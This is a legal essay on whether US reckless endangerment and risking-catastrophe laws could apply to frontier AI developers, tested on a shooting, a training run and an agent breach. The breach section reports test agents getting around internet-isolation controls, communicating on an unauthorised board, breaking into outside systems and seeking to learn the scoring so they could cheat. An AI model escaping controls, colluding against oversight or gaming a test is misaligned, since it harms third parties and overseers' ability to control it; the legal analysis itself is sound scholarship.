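# Could existing criminal endangerment and public nuisance law reach frontier AI developers?

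## Crimes, civil suits and three test cases

Reckless endangerment is the crime of recklessly putting other people in danger of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the use of a road or a river. Depending on the state, it can be a crime, a civil wrong or both. Lawmakers and judges developed these doctrines for problems like guns, cars, factories and blocked highways. Some writers on AI safety now argue that the doctrines also apply to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

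Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI development on its default course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. The dangers they list are loss of control over powerful systems, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and entrenched authoritarian rule. David Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, as Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Krueger has also written about the prospect of a lawsuit over this risk. People who hold such views might naturally ask whether it is already illegal to build something that could kill a great many people if it malfunctioned.

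Someone who fires a rifle into the air above a town can be guilty of a crime even if the bullet hits no one. A contractor who knowingly puts weak steel into a bridge may face charges before the bridge falls. Courts are familiar with these dangers because stray bullets and weak bridges have killed people many times, but no court has yet dealt with a death caused by an AI system that escaped human control. Although a company that keeps building a product it warns could cause mass death may at first seem worse than the shooter or the contractor, a prosecutor would have to show that the new danger is of a kind the law already punishes. Lawyers can define that kind broadly, as careless work on anything that lives depend on, or very narrowly.

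A related question is whether an American company would break federal law by secretly building an AI that may cause human extinction, if the people involved know this but wish nobody any harm. The definition of domestic terrorism covers acts dangerous to human life, but only where the actor seems to aim at coercing a population or influencing a government, and a company seeking profit has no such aim. *AI Labs Wouldn’t be Convicted of Treason or Sedition*, which also tries to fit old crimes to AI companies, concludes that treason and sedition charges would fail too. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* instead calls for a new law that draws a sharp line against further growth in AI capabilities.

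### Who brings a case, and what a court can do

Most of the relevant law is state law. The Federal Judicial Center's *Federal Courts and What They Do* explains that most crimes concern matters the Constitution leaves to the states. Robbery, for example, is a crime under state law, and only special kinds, such as robbing a federally insured bank, are federal offences. State courts also hear most criminal cases and most injury suits, and they are the final authority on the meaning of their own state's law, according to the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*. The question about AI therefore has to be answered state by state, and a developer with users in every state may have to deal with the laws of many of them.

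Only the government prosecutes crimes. It can do so without a complaint from a victim, and even when there is no particular victim. States, for example, punish drunk drivers who hit no one. In a civil case, a person, a company or a public body sues. One important plaintiff is the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who is usually elected and brings civil suits for the public. In some states, the attorney general also prosecutes crimes. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

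Criminal punishment ranges from fines to prison and, rarely, death. A company cannot go to prison, though its executives can. A civil court can award damages, which is money for harm done, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages merely move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can put a company on probation with a supervised compliance programme. Someone who wants to halt a dangerous training run might still prefer an injunction, because a court can issue one before the harm happens, while a conviction comes only after a long process.

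Civil and criminal cases also require different amounts of proof. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which the U.S. Courts describe as a much greater burden, and in a federal trial must convince every juror. Many states require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", before a jury may add punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, defines this as evidence that leaves "a firm belief or conviction" that the claim is highly probable.

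These standards govern how firmly facts must be proved, which is separate from how large a risk must be. A prosecutor who charges a developer with endangerment must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a serious enough risk existed and that the defendant had the required state of mind about it, but need not prove that a catastrophe will happen. A one-in-twenty chance of mass death could be serious enough, but it would be hard to prove that the chance was one in twenty and not one in a million.

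### Four states of mind

A crime normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty mind. American lawyers classify guilty minds using the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many state legislatures used for their own criminal codes. Older statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The Code offers legislatures four defined terms instead, which are set out in Open Casebook's teaching text *MPC culpability definitions*. In *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, Antill calls the scheme dominant in American criminal law. Pennsylvania's statute, *General requirements of culpability*, is close to a copy but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely".

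From most to least blameworthy, and with a driver as the example each time, the four are:

- **Purpose.** The harm is the person's conscious object. A driver steers at an enemy in order to hit him.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the harm is practically certain. A driver in a hurry goes straight through a crowd that fills the street. He would rather hurt nobody, but he knows that he will.
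- **Recklessness.** The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. A driver races past a school as classes end, aware that a child may step out, and trusts to luck.
- **Negligence.** The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, and the failure to notice is itself a gross deviation from reasonable care. A driver backs out of a driveway without a glance behind, and the thought of a child there never enters her head.

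Hardly anyone accuses AI developers of wanting a catastrophe. Proving knowledge would fail too, because it requires harm to be "practically certain", and even the gloomiest forecasts put catastrophe only at "more likely than not". That leaves recklessness as the natural charge. The Code's definition gives no percentage, so a jury must decide what risk counts as substantial. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and the jury must consider the nature and purpose of the conduct, so a developer could point to new medicines or to a rival who would build the same thing with less care. Recklessness is enough where a statute names no state of mind, and "person" includes a corporation where relevant.

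AI models are hard to predict. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, says this arguably protects developers from charges that require them to have acted knowingly or wilfully. It is a weaker defence against recklessness, because a developer who knows that nobody can predict a powerful model's behaviour knows something about the risk of using it.

### What a developer does, and where danger arises

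Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how companies make and release these models. A developer gathers vast amounts of text and computing power. The model starts as a large array of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. A learning algorithm gives the model part of a text, compares its guess about what comes next with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After many rounds, the developer trains the model further, much of it by trial and error with rewards for success, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the general design, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line and cannot simply determine it by inspecting the weights. Any guilty mind must therefore concern a decision to train, test or release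 the model, since no person chose the particular harmful act.

Developers next test the model and use it inside the company. Testers measure what it can do and how often it does things it should not. Developers also use their strongest models for AI research, sometimes long before releasing them to the public. Outsiders can be harmed at this stage if a model escapes its test environment or a thief copies its weights. Ramakrishnan also points to theoretical arguments that training for long, complex tasks may make models more prone to deception, because it favours strategic planning.

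Releasing a model creates a risk of misuse. In a closed release, people use the model through a website or programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off accounts. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back. Developers may also give trusted groups access first, as Anthropic did with a model whose hacking ability worried it. Developers themselves acknowledge some of these dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

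### The shooting case

The legal doctrines can be tested on the same three situations, one for each of these stages. In the shooting case, which belongs to the release stage, a user deliberately kills people after planning the attack with a chatbot's help.

The shooting case resembles real events. The family of a victim of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University has brought a federal suit against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in the planning. Other suits concern the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026), alleges that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the shooter's account months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team judged the user a credible and specific threat. If the plaintiffs can prove this,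 their case is much stronger than one in which the company knew only that some of its many users would be violent. The shooting case therefore needs testing both with and without a warning about the particular user.

### The breach case

In the breach case, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escape during testing and break into another organisation's computers, and nobody is physically injured. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained some private data there and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the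 road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

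What people at OpenAI knew beforehand would matter most to a prosecutor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says an internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and its monitoring raised the alarm only on July 19. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues cannot settle whether this was reckless, because their agreement with OpenAI left the effectiveness of the company's safeguards out of scope.

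Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also argues that no existing offence squarely fits. A human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind to attribute to its maker. This is a strong objection to treating the agents' break-in as the company's own crime, but a weaker one to a charge based on the company's decision to run the tests as it did, because humans made that decision.

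### The training case

In this case, a company trains a stronger model although its own staff think it might cause a catastrophe, and no harm has happened yet. People worried about extinction most want the law to reach this situation, but it gives a prosecutor the least evidence, because there is no victim or damaged computer, only a risk and some people's beliefs about it. The case depends heavily on who holds those beliefs and how firmly. A chief scientist who puts the chance of disaster at one in five would help the prosecution more than one engineer who puts it at one in a hundred, and the defence can call other experts who think both numbers are baseless.

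The company's internal records would be the main evidence, so a company that never asked its staff about catastrophic risks would leave less evidence for prosecutors. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of civil liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. The prospect of prison could discourage them even more.

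## Reckless endangerment, element by element

American legislatures used to pass separate statutes for particular dangers, such as reckless driving and the careless use of guns. In 1962 the *Model Penal Code* proposed a single crime that covers endangerment by any means. Under its section 211.2, a person commits a misdemeanor by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". An injury is serious if it creates a substantial risk of death, disfigures someone permanently or disables part of the body for a long time.

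Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person*, section 2705 of the state's criminal code, repeats this wording and makes the crime a second-degree misdemeanor, which carries up to two years in prison. Maryland's *Reckless endangerment* statute sets a maximum of five years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both. But Maryland exempts the manufacture, production and sale of products, and a developer there would argue that an AI model is a product.

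New York has two grades of the offence. Section 120.20 of its Penal Law covers recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury and carries a maximum of 364 days in jail. Section 120.25, published by the New York State Senate as *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, is a class D felony with a maximum of seven years. It requires both a "grave risk of death" and "circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life".

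The leading case on that last phrase is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Feingold* (2006). Larry Feingold, a lawyer, filled his twelfth-floor Manhattan apartment with gas in a suicide attempt. Hours later a spark set off an explosion that heavily damaged several neighbouring apartments but seriously injured no one else. The trial judge convicted him of the felony but found that he had been absorbed in his own troubles and not depravedly indifferent to other people. The Court of Appeals reduced the conviction to the misdemeanor, holding that depraved indifference is a state of mind and that endangering many people does not prove it.

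This makes the New York felony a poor fit for AI developers. Under the New York Courts' model jury instruction, *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree*, the defendant must be someone who "does not care how the risk turns out". A company that employs safety researchers and sometimes delays a release can show that it cares, even if its precautions are inadequate. The judges in *Feingold* agreed that a person who derails a train to kill himself, with passengers in the other cars, would be a clear case of indifference. Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove indifference, but few AI companies will leave evidence that plain.

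Florida, where the attorney general is investigating ChatGPT's part in a shooting, has a broader offence with much lighter penalties. The Florida Senate's *Culpable negligence* (2024), section 784.05 of the state's statutes, makes it a misdemeanor to expose another person to personal injury through culpable negligence. The maximum is 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, or a year in jail if someone is injured. In the Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *A.C., a Juvenile v. the State of Florida* (2025), a 14-year-old had smeared deodorant gel around a classroom, and his teacher slipped and fell. The judges held that the state had to show "gross and flagrant" negligence, such as reckless disregard for other people's safety, but not that death or great bodily harm was likely. Manslaughter by culpable negligence carries up to 15 years in Florida, but it requires conduct that was likely to cause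 death or great bodily injury.

Federal law has no general offence of reckless endangerment, and neither does California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. California punishes particular kinds of endangerment, such as reckless driving and endangering a child, and its prosecutors can charge manslaughter or murder once somebody has died. But California is the state best placed to prosecute these companies, and it lacks the most obvious charge for a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Pennsylvania and New York do have a general offence, but a prosecutor there would first have to show that the crime took place at least partly in that state.

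Where the offence exists, the argument against a developer has five steps: (1) the company puts other people in danger of death by training, testing or releasing a model; (2) the risk is substantial; (3) the benefits do not justify it; (4) taking it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act; and (5) the people in charge know about the risk and go ahead anyway.

### Real danger and speculative danger

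In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed Mary Trowbridge's conviction for reckless endangerment. She had pointed a BB gun at two police officers, who took cover and drew their own guns, but hers was unloaded and could not have shot anyone. The court wrote, "Danger, and not merely the apprehension of danger, must be created." The prosecution must show an actual present ability to inflict harm. The court contrasted an earlier case where pulling the trigger on a live cartridge was enough for a conviction, even though it misfired.

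Experts disagree about whether a model built by current methods could cause a catastrophe at all, so a defence lawyer could compare it to a gun that nobody has shown to be loaded. A gun can be checked for bullets afterwards, but if a training run ends without incident, nobody can check whether it could have caused a catastrophe. The prosecutor could stress the words "may place" in the statute, which seem to allow for some uncertainty, although Pennsylvania's judges have read them more strictly. Evidence of what the model can do would help the prosecutor more. If a developer's own tests show that a model can escape its controls, or can help a novice make a biological weapon, the prosecutor has something like proof that the gun was loaded. A forecast that some future model will be dangerous is much weaker evidence.

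Familiar dangers are easier to prosecute because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that they can kill. Nobody in *Feingold* needed an expert to explain that gas explodes. Pennsylvania courts have upheld the conviction of a woman who fired a warning shot into the air in Philadelphia, and overturned that of a man who fired into a wooded hillside behind his house, away from other people. In both cases, everyone understood what a bullet does, and the dispute was about where it might land. In an AI case, the prosecutor would have to prove both that AI can kill people in the way alleged and that it might have done so here. The company could also argue that, because the danger was new, it had no fair notice that the crime covered its work.

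A prosecutor can reduce the novelty by describing the conduct precisely. In one Connecticut Supreme Court case, a man had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and made other installation mistakes. Installing a heater is normally safe, but the court held that installing one this way created a substantial risk of catastrophic fire. A charge based on running a hacking test with weakened safeguards and a faulty barrier to the internet would resemble a charge over bad wiring. This approach would not help a prosecutor who objects to any training of powerful models, however careful.

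### How large a risk is substantial?

The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) is the case that helps prosecutors most here. In 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, out of control, and hit and killed another skier. Prosecutors charged him with reckless manslaughter. The county court dismissed the charge because it did not consider his skiing dangerous enough. On appeal, a district court agreed, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not, and skiing too fast rarely kills anyone.

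The Supreme Court disagreed and sent Hall to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", because a court must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its magnitude. The opinion's example is a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The risk is substantial even though the chance of death is at most one in six. A high chance of a very minor injury is probably not a substantial risk.

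The court decided only that there was enough evidence to hold a trial. According to the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Hall* (2002), the jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime that does not require awareness of the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports that he received 90 days in jail and three years' probation.

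*Hall* makes it easier to argue that a small chance of human extinction is a substantial risk, but it does not address how to count the people who might die. If a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8 million, but the risk to each person is only 0.1%. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Conduct | Chance that anyone dies | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
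|---|---|---|---|
| Firing a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at one person | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 0.17 |
| Training run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Training run with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Pollutant that gives each of 8 billion people a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | Practically certain | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

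If the law measures expected deaths, the 1-in-1,000 training run is 48 million times worse than firing the revolver. If it measures the risk to each person, the training run is about 167 times less serious, like firing a gun with 1,000 chambers and one bullet. A jury might call even that risk substantial, since few people would let a stranger fire such a gun at them for no good reason. The choice of measure matters more clearly when the risk is one in a million. A jury would probably dismiss that risk to one person as trivial, but the expected number of deaths would still be 8,000.

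If risk is measured by expected deaths, a 1-in-48-billion chance of extinction would count the same as the revolver, and no one can reliably tell a chance that small from zero. Almost any research that could conceivably lead to disaster would then carry a substantial risk. A court that used this reading would need to set a minimum probability below which it ignored the number of possible victims.

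Neither measure captures everything. The pollutant matches the 1-in-1,000 training run in both expected deaths and risk to each person, but the training run would most likely kill nobody, while the pollutant is practically certain to kill millions. A polluter who understood that would be acting knowingly, not just recklessly. Criminal law treats the polluter and the developer very differently, and a developer's lawyer would say that it should.

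The cases point in both directions. Under *Hall*, the magnitude of the harm counts, which favours the expected-harm reading, and the risk can be "to another generally" rather than to a specific individual. But the examples in *Hall* concern how badly one person might be hurt, and the judges were not asked whether a risk to a thousand people is worse than the same risk to one. The Philadelphia warning shot case helps the prosecution somewhat. A bullet fired into the air is very unlikely to hit any particular resident, but the judges upheld the conviction because a stray shot is much more dangerous in a crowded neighbourhood. That reasoning makes sense only if small risks to many people can add up.

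The developer's best precedent is the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Griego* (2018). Police had twice arrested Isidore Griego for drunk driving, once after he swerved across a road and once after they found him asleep at the wheel with the engine running. Prosecutors charged him with attempted reckless manslaughter of "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". The court held that the prosecution had to show a substantial risk to "an actual, discernible person", not just to the public at large. Otherwise, it reasoned, prosecutors could turn speeding or running a red light into a felony. Two judges dissented, arguing that a driver who careers down a road he knows to be busy takes the same risk whether or not somebody happens to come within range.

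A developer could cite *Griego* to argue that the jury must consider the risk to each person separately. The prosecutor could reply that the convictions in *Griego* failed because nobody was close enough to be in danger, whereas everyone is exposed to a risk of extinction. *Griego* also concerned attempted manslaughter, and other states need not apply it to their endangerment statutes. Since *Hall* treats substantiality as a question of fact, a judge would probably let the jury hear how many people were at risk and decide how much weight to give that number. Some states also have a crime of risking a catastrophe, which better fits a danger to large numbers of people.

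### Benefits, industry custom and missing rules

Even a very large risk can be justified. The Colorado Supreme Court gives the example of an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient, which a surgeon may perform if the patient would certainly die without it. In Hall's case, the only benefit to weigh against the danger was his own enjoyment. The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Com. v. Howard, G* describes reckless endangerment as conduct with a serious risk "out of proportion to any utility the conduct might have".

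AI developers can point to much larger benefits than a skier can, such as new medicines. A prosecutor could answer that the surgeon's patient agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it, while most people endangered by an AI system have not agreed to the risk. She could also argue that only the benefit gained by taking the particular risk should count. If a company skipped a safety test to release a model a month earlier, that benefit is one month's earlier access, not everything AI might do for medicine. This argument works well against carelessness, but less well against a company that takes every known precaution and still faces a danger it cannot remove.

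Developers also argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code* (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*) provides a defence for conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a greater harm. But a defendant who recklessly helped to create the dilemma, or recklessly misjudged the need to act, cannot use it against a charge of recklessness. A company that had helped to start the race would have trouble arguing that it had not recklessly helped to create the dilemma. It would also have to explain why it was necessary to build the dangerous system when it could have asked the government to restrain every developer.

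The prosecution must also prove a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person. If every leading developer tests and releases models in roughly the same way, the defendant will say that it did what careful companies do. Industry custom is good evidence but does not settle the matter. In a 1932 negligence case, Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most of the trade did not supply them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But a criminal jury might find it harder to call conduct a gross deviation when all of the company's competitors do the same.

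A gross deviation is easier to prove when the defendant has broken a safety rule. A Colorado statute requires skiers to avoid people below them on the slope. The Colorado Supreme Court noted that breaking this statute might not by itself make Hall a criminal, but that breaking it so extremely could be evidence of a gross deviation. Without such a rule, a case can fail. In 1980 Pennsylvania judges overturned the convictions of a man whose boat had hit another at night and killed a passenger, partly because the prosecution had not proved which boat had the right of way or how fast boats were allowed to go on the lake.

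AI has few rules like that. No statute sets a maximum acceptable chance of losing control of a model, or says how strong the barriers around a hacking test must be. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company ignored its own framework, prosecutors could point to a breach of duty similar to the skier's. A company that wrote a vague framework and followed it would be legally safer, whatever its actual risks.

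### Awareness of the risk

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Scott Murray* (Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2025), a bullet from Murray's gun went through his closet and the kitchen of the apartment next door. He told the police he had picked the gun up off his bed and it "went off". The trial judge convicted him of reckless endangerment for mishandling a deadly weapon in a crowded building. The Superior Court reversed the conviction because the prosecution had proved what happened, but not that Murray had realised there was a risk and chosen to go on. Similarly, an accident with an AI system would not by itself prove that anyone at the company had been reckless.

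Earlier warnings make awareness much easier to prove. Pennsylvania judges have upheld the conviction of a woman whose horse wandered onto a road and collided with a car, because the police had already warned her of this danger. Just Security cites the California case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs, ignored advice to muzzle and train them, and saw about 30 incidents in which they threatened people or other animals or were out of control. The dogs then killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. On review, the California Supreme Court held that the charge requires awareness of endangering another person's life.

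AI executives may say that they took the danger seriously and believed their safeguards had made it negligible. If a jury believes them, they were not reckless, even if their confidence was foolish. But a prosecutor does not have to prove that they expected a catastrophe, only that they knew a substantial risk remained after their precautions and went ahead. Many have spoken publicly about extreme dangers from AI, which is more evidence of awareness than prosecutors usually have, but a general warning about the technology is not an admission that a particular model is dangerous. The company could also dispute whose knowledge counts as its own.

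### Testing the offence on the three cases

In the shooting case, people died, so prosecutors would probably prefer a homicide charge. They could still charge endangerment for bystanders whom the gunman put at risk but did not hit. If the company had no warning about the user, the charge would fail first on the requirement that the risk be unjustifiable. A developer with a very large number of users can be nearly certain that some of them will plan violence, and the total risk across all users may well be substantial. Carmakers know the same about their customers, but that knowledge doesn't make selling cars a crime. To show that the risk was unjustifiable, a prosecutor would need to prove that the company had left out a cheap and obvious safeguard.

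A warning about the particular user changes this, because the company loses almost nothing by refusing service to one dangerous person. The first difficulty is then proving the conduct element. Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act can be a crime only if the offence expressly includes it or the law imposes a duty to act. A company that closed the account but did not call the police could argue that it had no such duty. But a company that kept answering the user's questions about weapons after its own reviewers had judged him a credible threat could not call this a mere failure to act. Its lawyers would probably contest awareness instead, arguing that the people who made the decisions never saw the warning.

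In the breach case, the charge fails first on danger, because breaking into computers and taking data does not by itself put anyone at risk of death or serious injury. Even Florida's weaker statute requires exposure to personal injury. A prosecutor could argue that agents which broke into one network might just as easily have broken into a hospital's. New York's drafters gave opening the lions' cage at a zoo as an example of depraved indifference, and that would be dangerous even if the lions hurt no one. But everyone knows that lions kill people, while the agents in July 2026 were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored. The prosecutor would need evidence that these agents could have reached systems on which lives depend and had some tendency to do so.

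The breach could matter more in a later prosecution. OpenAI and its competitors now know that agents under test can escape and attack outside computers. If a company ran similar tests with similar weaknesses and somebody died, the company would look more like the horse owner whom the police had already warned than like Murray with the gun that went off.

In the training case, danger is again the first element to fail, although awareness may be unusually easy to prove. Staff who think the new model might cause a catastrophe have recognised the risk, and so have any leaders who share their view. But a half-trained model may not yet be able to hurt anyone, and someone may still have to decide to release it or connect it to other systems before it can. Feingold's apartment was dangerous for hours before the spark because gas was already filling it. To show that a training run was already dangerous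 in the same way, a prosecutor would need evidence from the model itself, such as signs that it was trying to get around its controls and had the ability to succeed. Without such evidence, the charge would rest on the staff's predictions, and fear of harm is not enough in Pennsylvania.

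## Offences of risking a catastrophe

Some states have a crime of risking a catastrophe, which covers dangers to large numbers of people and comes from section 220.2 of the *Model Penal Code*. The drafters took the idea from European laws against creating a "common danger". In reasoning quoted by Justice Nix (1976) in *Commonwealth v. Hughes*, they treated fire as the prototype because ordinary people know that it can spread and needs special care. They put explosions, floods, avalanches and poison gas in the same category, and added radioactive material because new technology had made it a threat.

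The more serious crime in section 220.2 is causing a catastrophe by explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, collapse of a building, poison gas, radioactive material or another "harmful or destructive force or substance". A catch-all covers "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". This crime is a felony even if the defendant was only reckless. The lesser crime, a misdemeanor, is recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of" fire, explosives or the other listed means. It doesn't require that anyone come to harm.

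Pennsylvania copied this almost word for word into section 3302 of its criminal code, but made risking a catastrophe a felony with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. New Jersey's risk offence, in section 2C:17-2 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), has no list of means. It covers anyone who recklessly creates a risk of serious injury to five or more people, or of damage to five homes or to a building that normally holds 25 people. The model jury instruction, New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), has two elements, the risk and the recklessness. The usual maximum sentence is only 18 months.

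### The pier on the Delaware

The leading case concerns Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny, who controlled Pier 34 in Philadelphia and ran a banquet hall and an open-air nightclub there. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*, Justice Castille (2005), writing for the state's Supreme Court, set out the prosecution's evidence. Part of the pier collapsed in 1994, and engineers recommended a thorough survey of the rest, which the two men did not commission. In 1995 a contractor told them that the pier "wants to fall over", and his group advised rebuilding all of it. The men paid for a cheaper stabilisation instead and soon stopped the monitoring to save money. When the contractor returned in 1999, he estimated that the pier had moved an inch and a half and again recommended monitoring. Asbell replied that it would not uncover anything he didn't already know.

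In May 2000 a diver found steel pilings twisting and material leaking out of the structure. On the morning of May 18, Karetny called in Jess Tyson, a marine construction expert, because the cracks had grown. Tyson found that the pier had moved about eight inches in two days. He told the men that it would probably collapse that night between 8 and 9, as the tide went out. Karetny had employees cover the openings with steel plates, a folded rug and large flowerpots. The club opened as usual, and at about 8 p.m. the end of the pier fell into the river. Three women died and 43 people were injured.

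Two lower courts threw out the charge of risking a catastrophe. The trial judge accepted that the men had been reckless but held that they had not used any of the listed forces, and the appeal court thought they had merely failed to stop natural decay. The Supreme Court reinstated the charge, though it was deciding only whether the evidence justified a trial. It held that a means counts if it could cause a catastrophe, even if it is not on the list or dangerous in itself. Ignoring the danger might not amount to "employment" of such a means, but the men had also promoted the club, kept it open and hidden the cracks.

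That trial, in 2006, ended with a hung jury. Defence lawyers disputed that Tyson had given any warning on the day, and blamed the men who had inspected and repaired the pier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 trial ends in 2 pleas* (2007). Just before a retrial, Karetny pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and reckless endangerment, and prosecutors dropped his catastrophe charge. Asbell pleaded no contest, which has the same legal effect as a guilty plea, to all his charges, including risking a catastrophe. Prosecutors asked for three to 15 years in prison. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge declines to jail Pier 34 owner, operator* (2007) reports that the judge instead gave Asbell 11 to 22 months of house arrest and Karetny nine to 18 months, followed by years of probation. Prosecutors never persuaded a jury to convict on the catastrophe charge, even with a warning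 that was accurate almost to the hour.

### The engineer of Train 188

Prosecutors were less successful against Brandon Bostian, the engineer of Amtrak Train 188. On May 12, 2015, he accelerated to 106 miles per hour as he approached a Philadelphia curve with a limit of 50. The train derailed, killing eight passengers and injuring more than 200 people. The city's district attorney declined to charge him, citing a lack of evidence. After a private complaint, a judge ordered charges, and the state attorney general took over the case. The main charge was causing a catastrophe rather than risking one.

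Two judges dismissed the case at different stages, and one, Barbara McDermott, said that "the law recognizes we're all human" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Judge Stabile (2020), in *Com. v. Bostian, B*, sent the case to trial because Bostian had memorised the route and driven through the curve 25 times at an average of 49 miles per hour. The appeal was about recklessness, not whether a speeding train fits the catch-all, which Stabile called "open-ended and not exhaustive".

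At trial, the defence argued that radio reports of people throwing rocks at trains had distracted Bostian, and he lost track of where he was. Federal investigators had reached a similar conclusion. Bostian had turned down a plea deal that would have removed the catastrophe charge, and the jury acquitted him of all charges in less than 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Brandon Bostian, engineer during fatal 2015 Amtrak crash, found not guilty* (2022). Juries do not give reasons, but this one probably saw a lapse of attention rather than a choice. An AI company would find that defence harder to use. Training a large model takes months, and managers can stop it at many points, so deciding to continue is much more like deciding to keep the club open.

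### Does an AI model fit the catch-all?

A Pennsylvania prosecutor would begin with *Karetny* and argue that if a nightclub on an unsafe pier can be a dangerous means, so can a model that can break into hospital networks or guide a novice in making a pathogen. Running the model or releasing it to the public would be the "employment" of that means.

The defence would answer with *ejusdem generis*, the canon that general words after a list cover only things similar to those on the list. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), justices of the US Supreme Court relied partly on this canon in deciding that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law about destroying records. Everything on Pennsylvania's list is a physical event, force or substance. An AI model is a file of numbers, which hurts people only when a person or a machine acts on its output. Nix's opinion in *Hughes* helps the defence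 because it describes the forces the law covers as "inherently dangerous".

Asbell and Karetny relied on the same canon and lost. The wording also favours the prosecutor because it contains two catch-alls, and the second would add nothing to the first if it covered only forces and substances. The drafters' remark about radioactive material suggests that they expected technology to produce new ways to cause a catastrophe.

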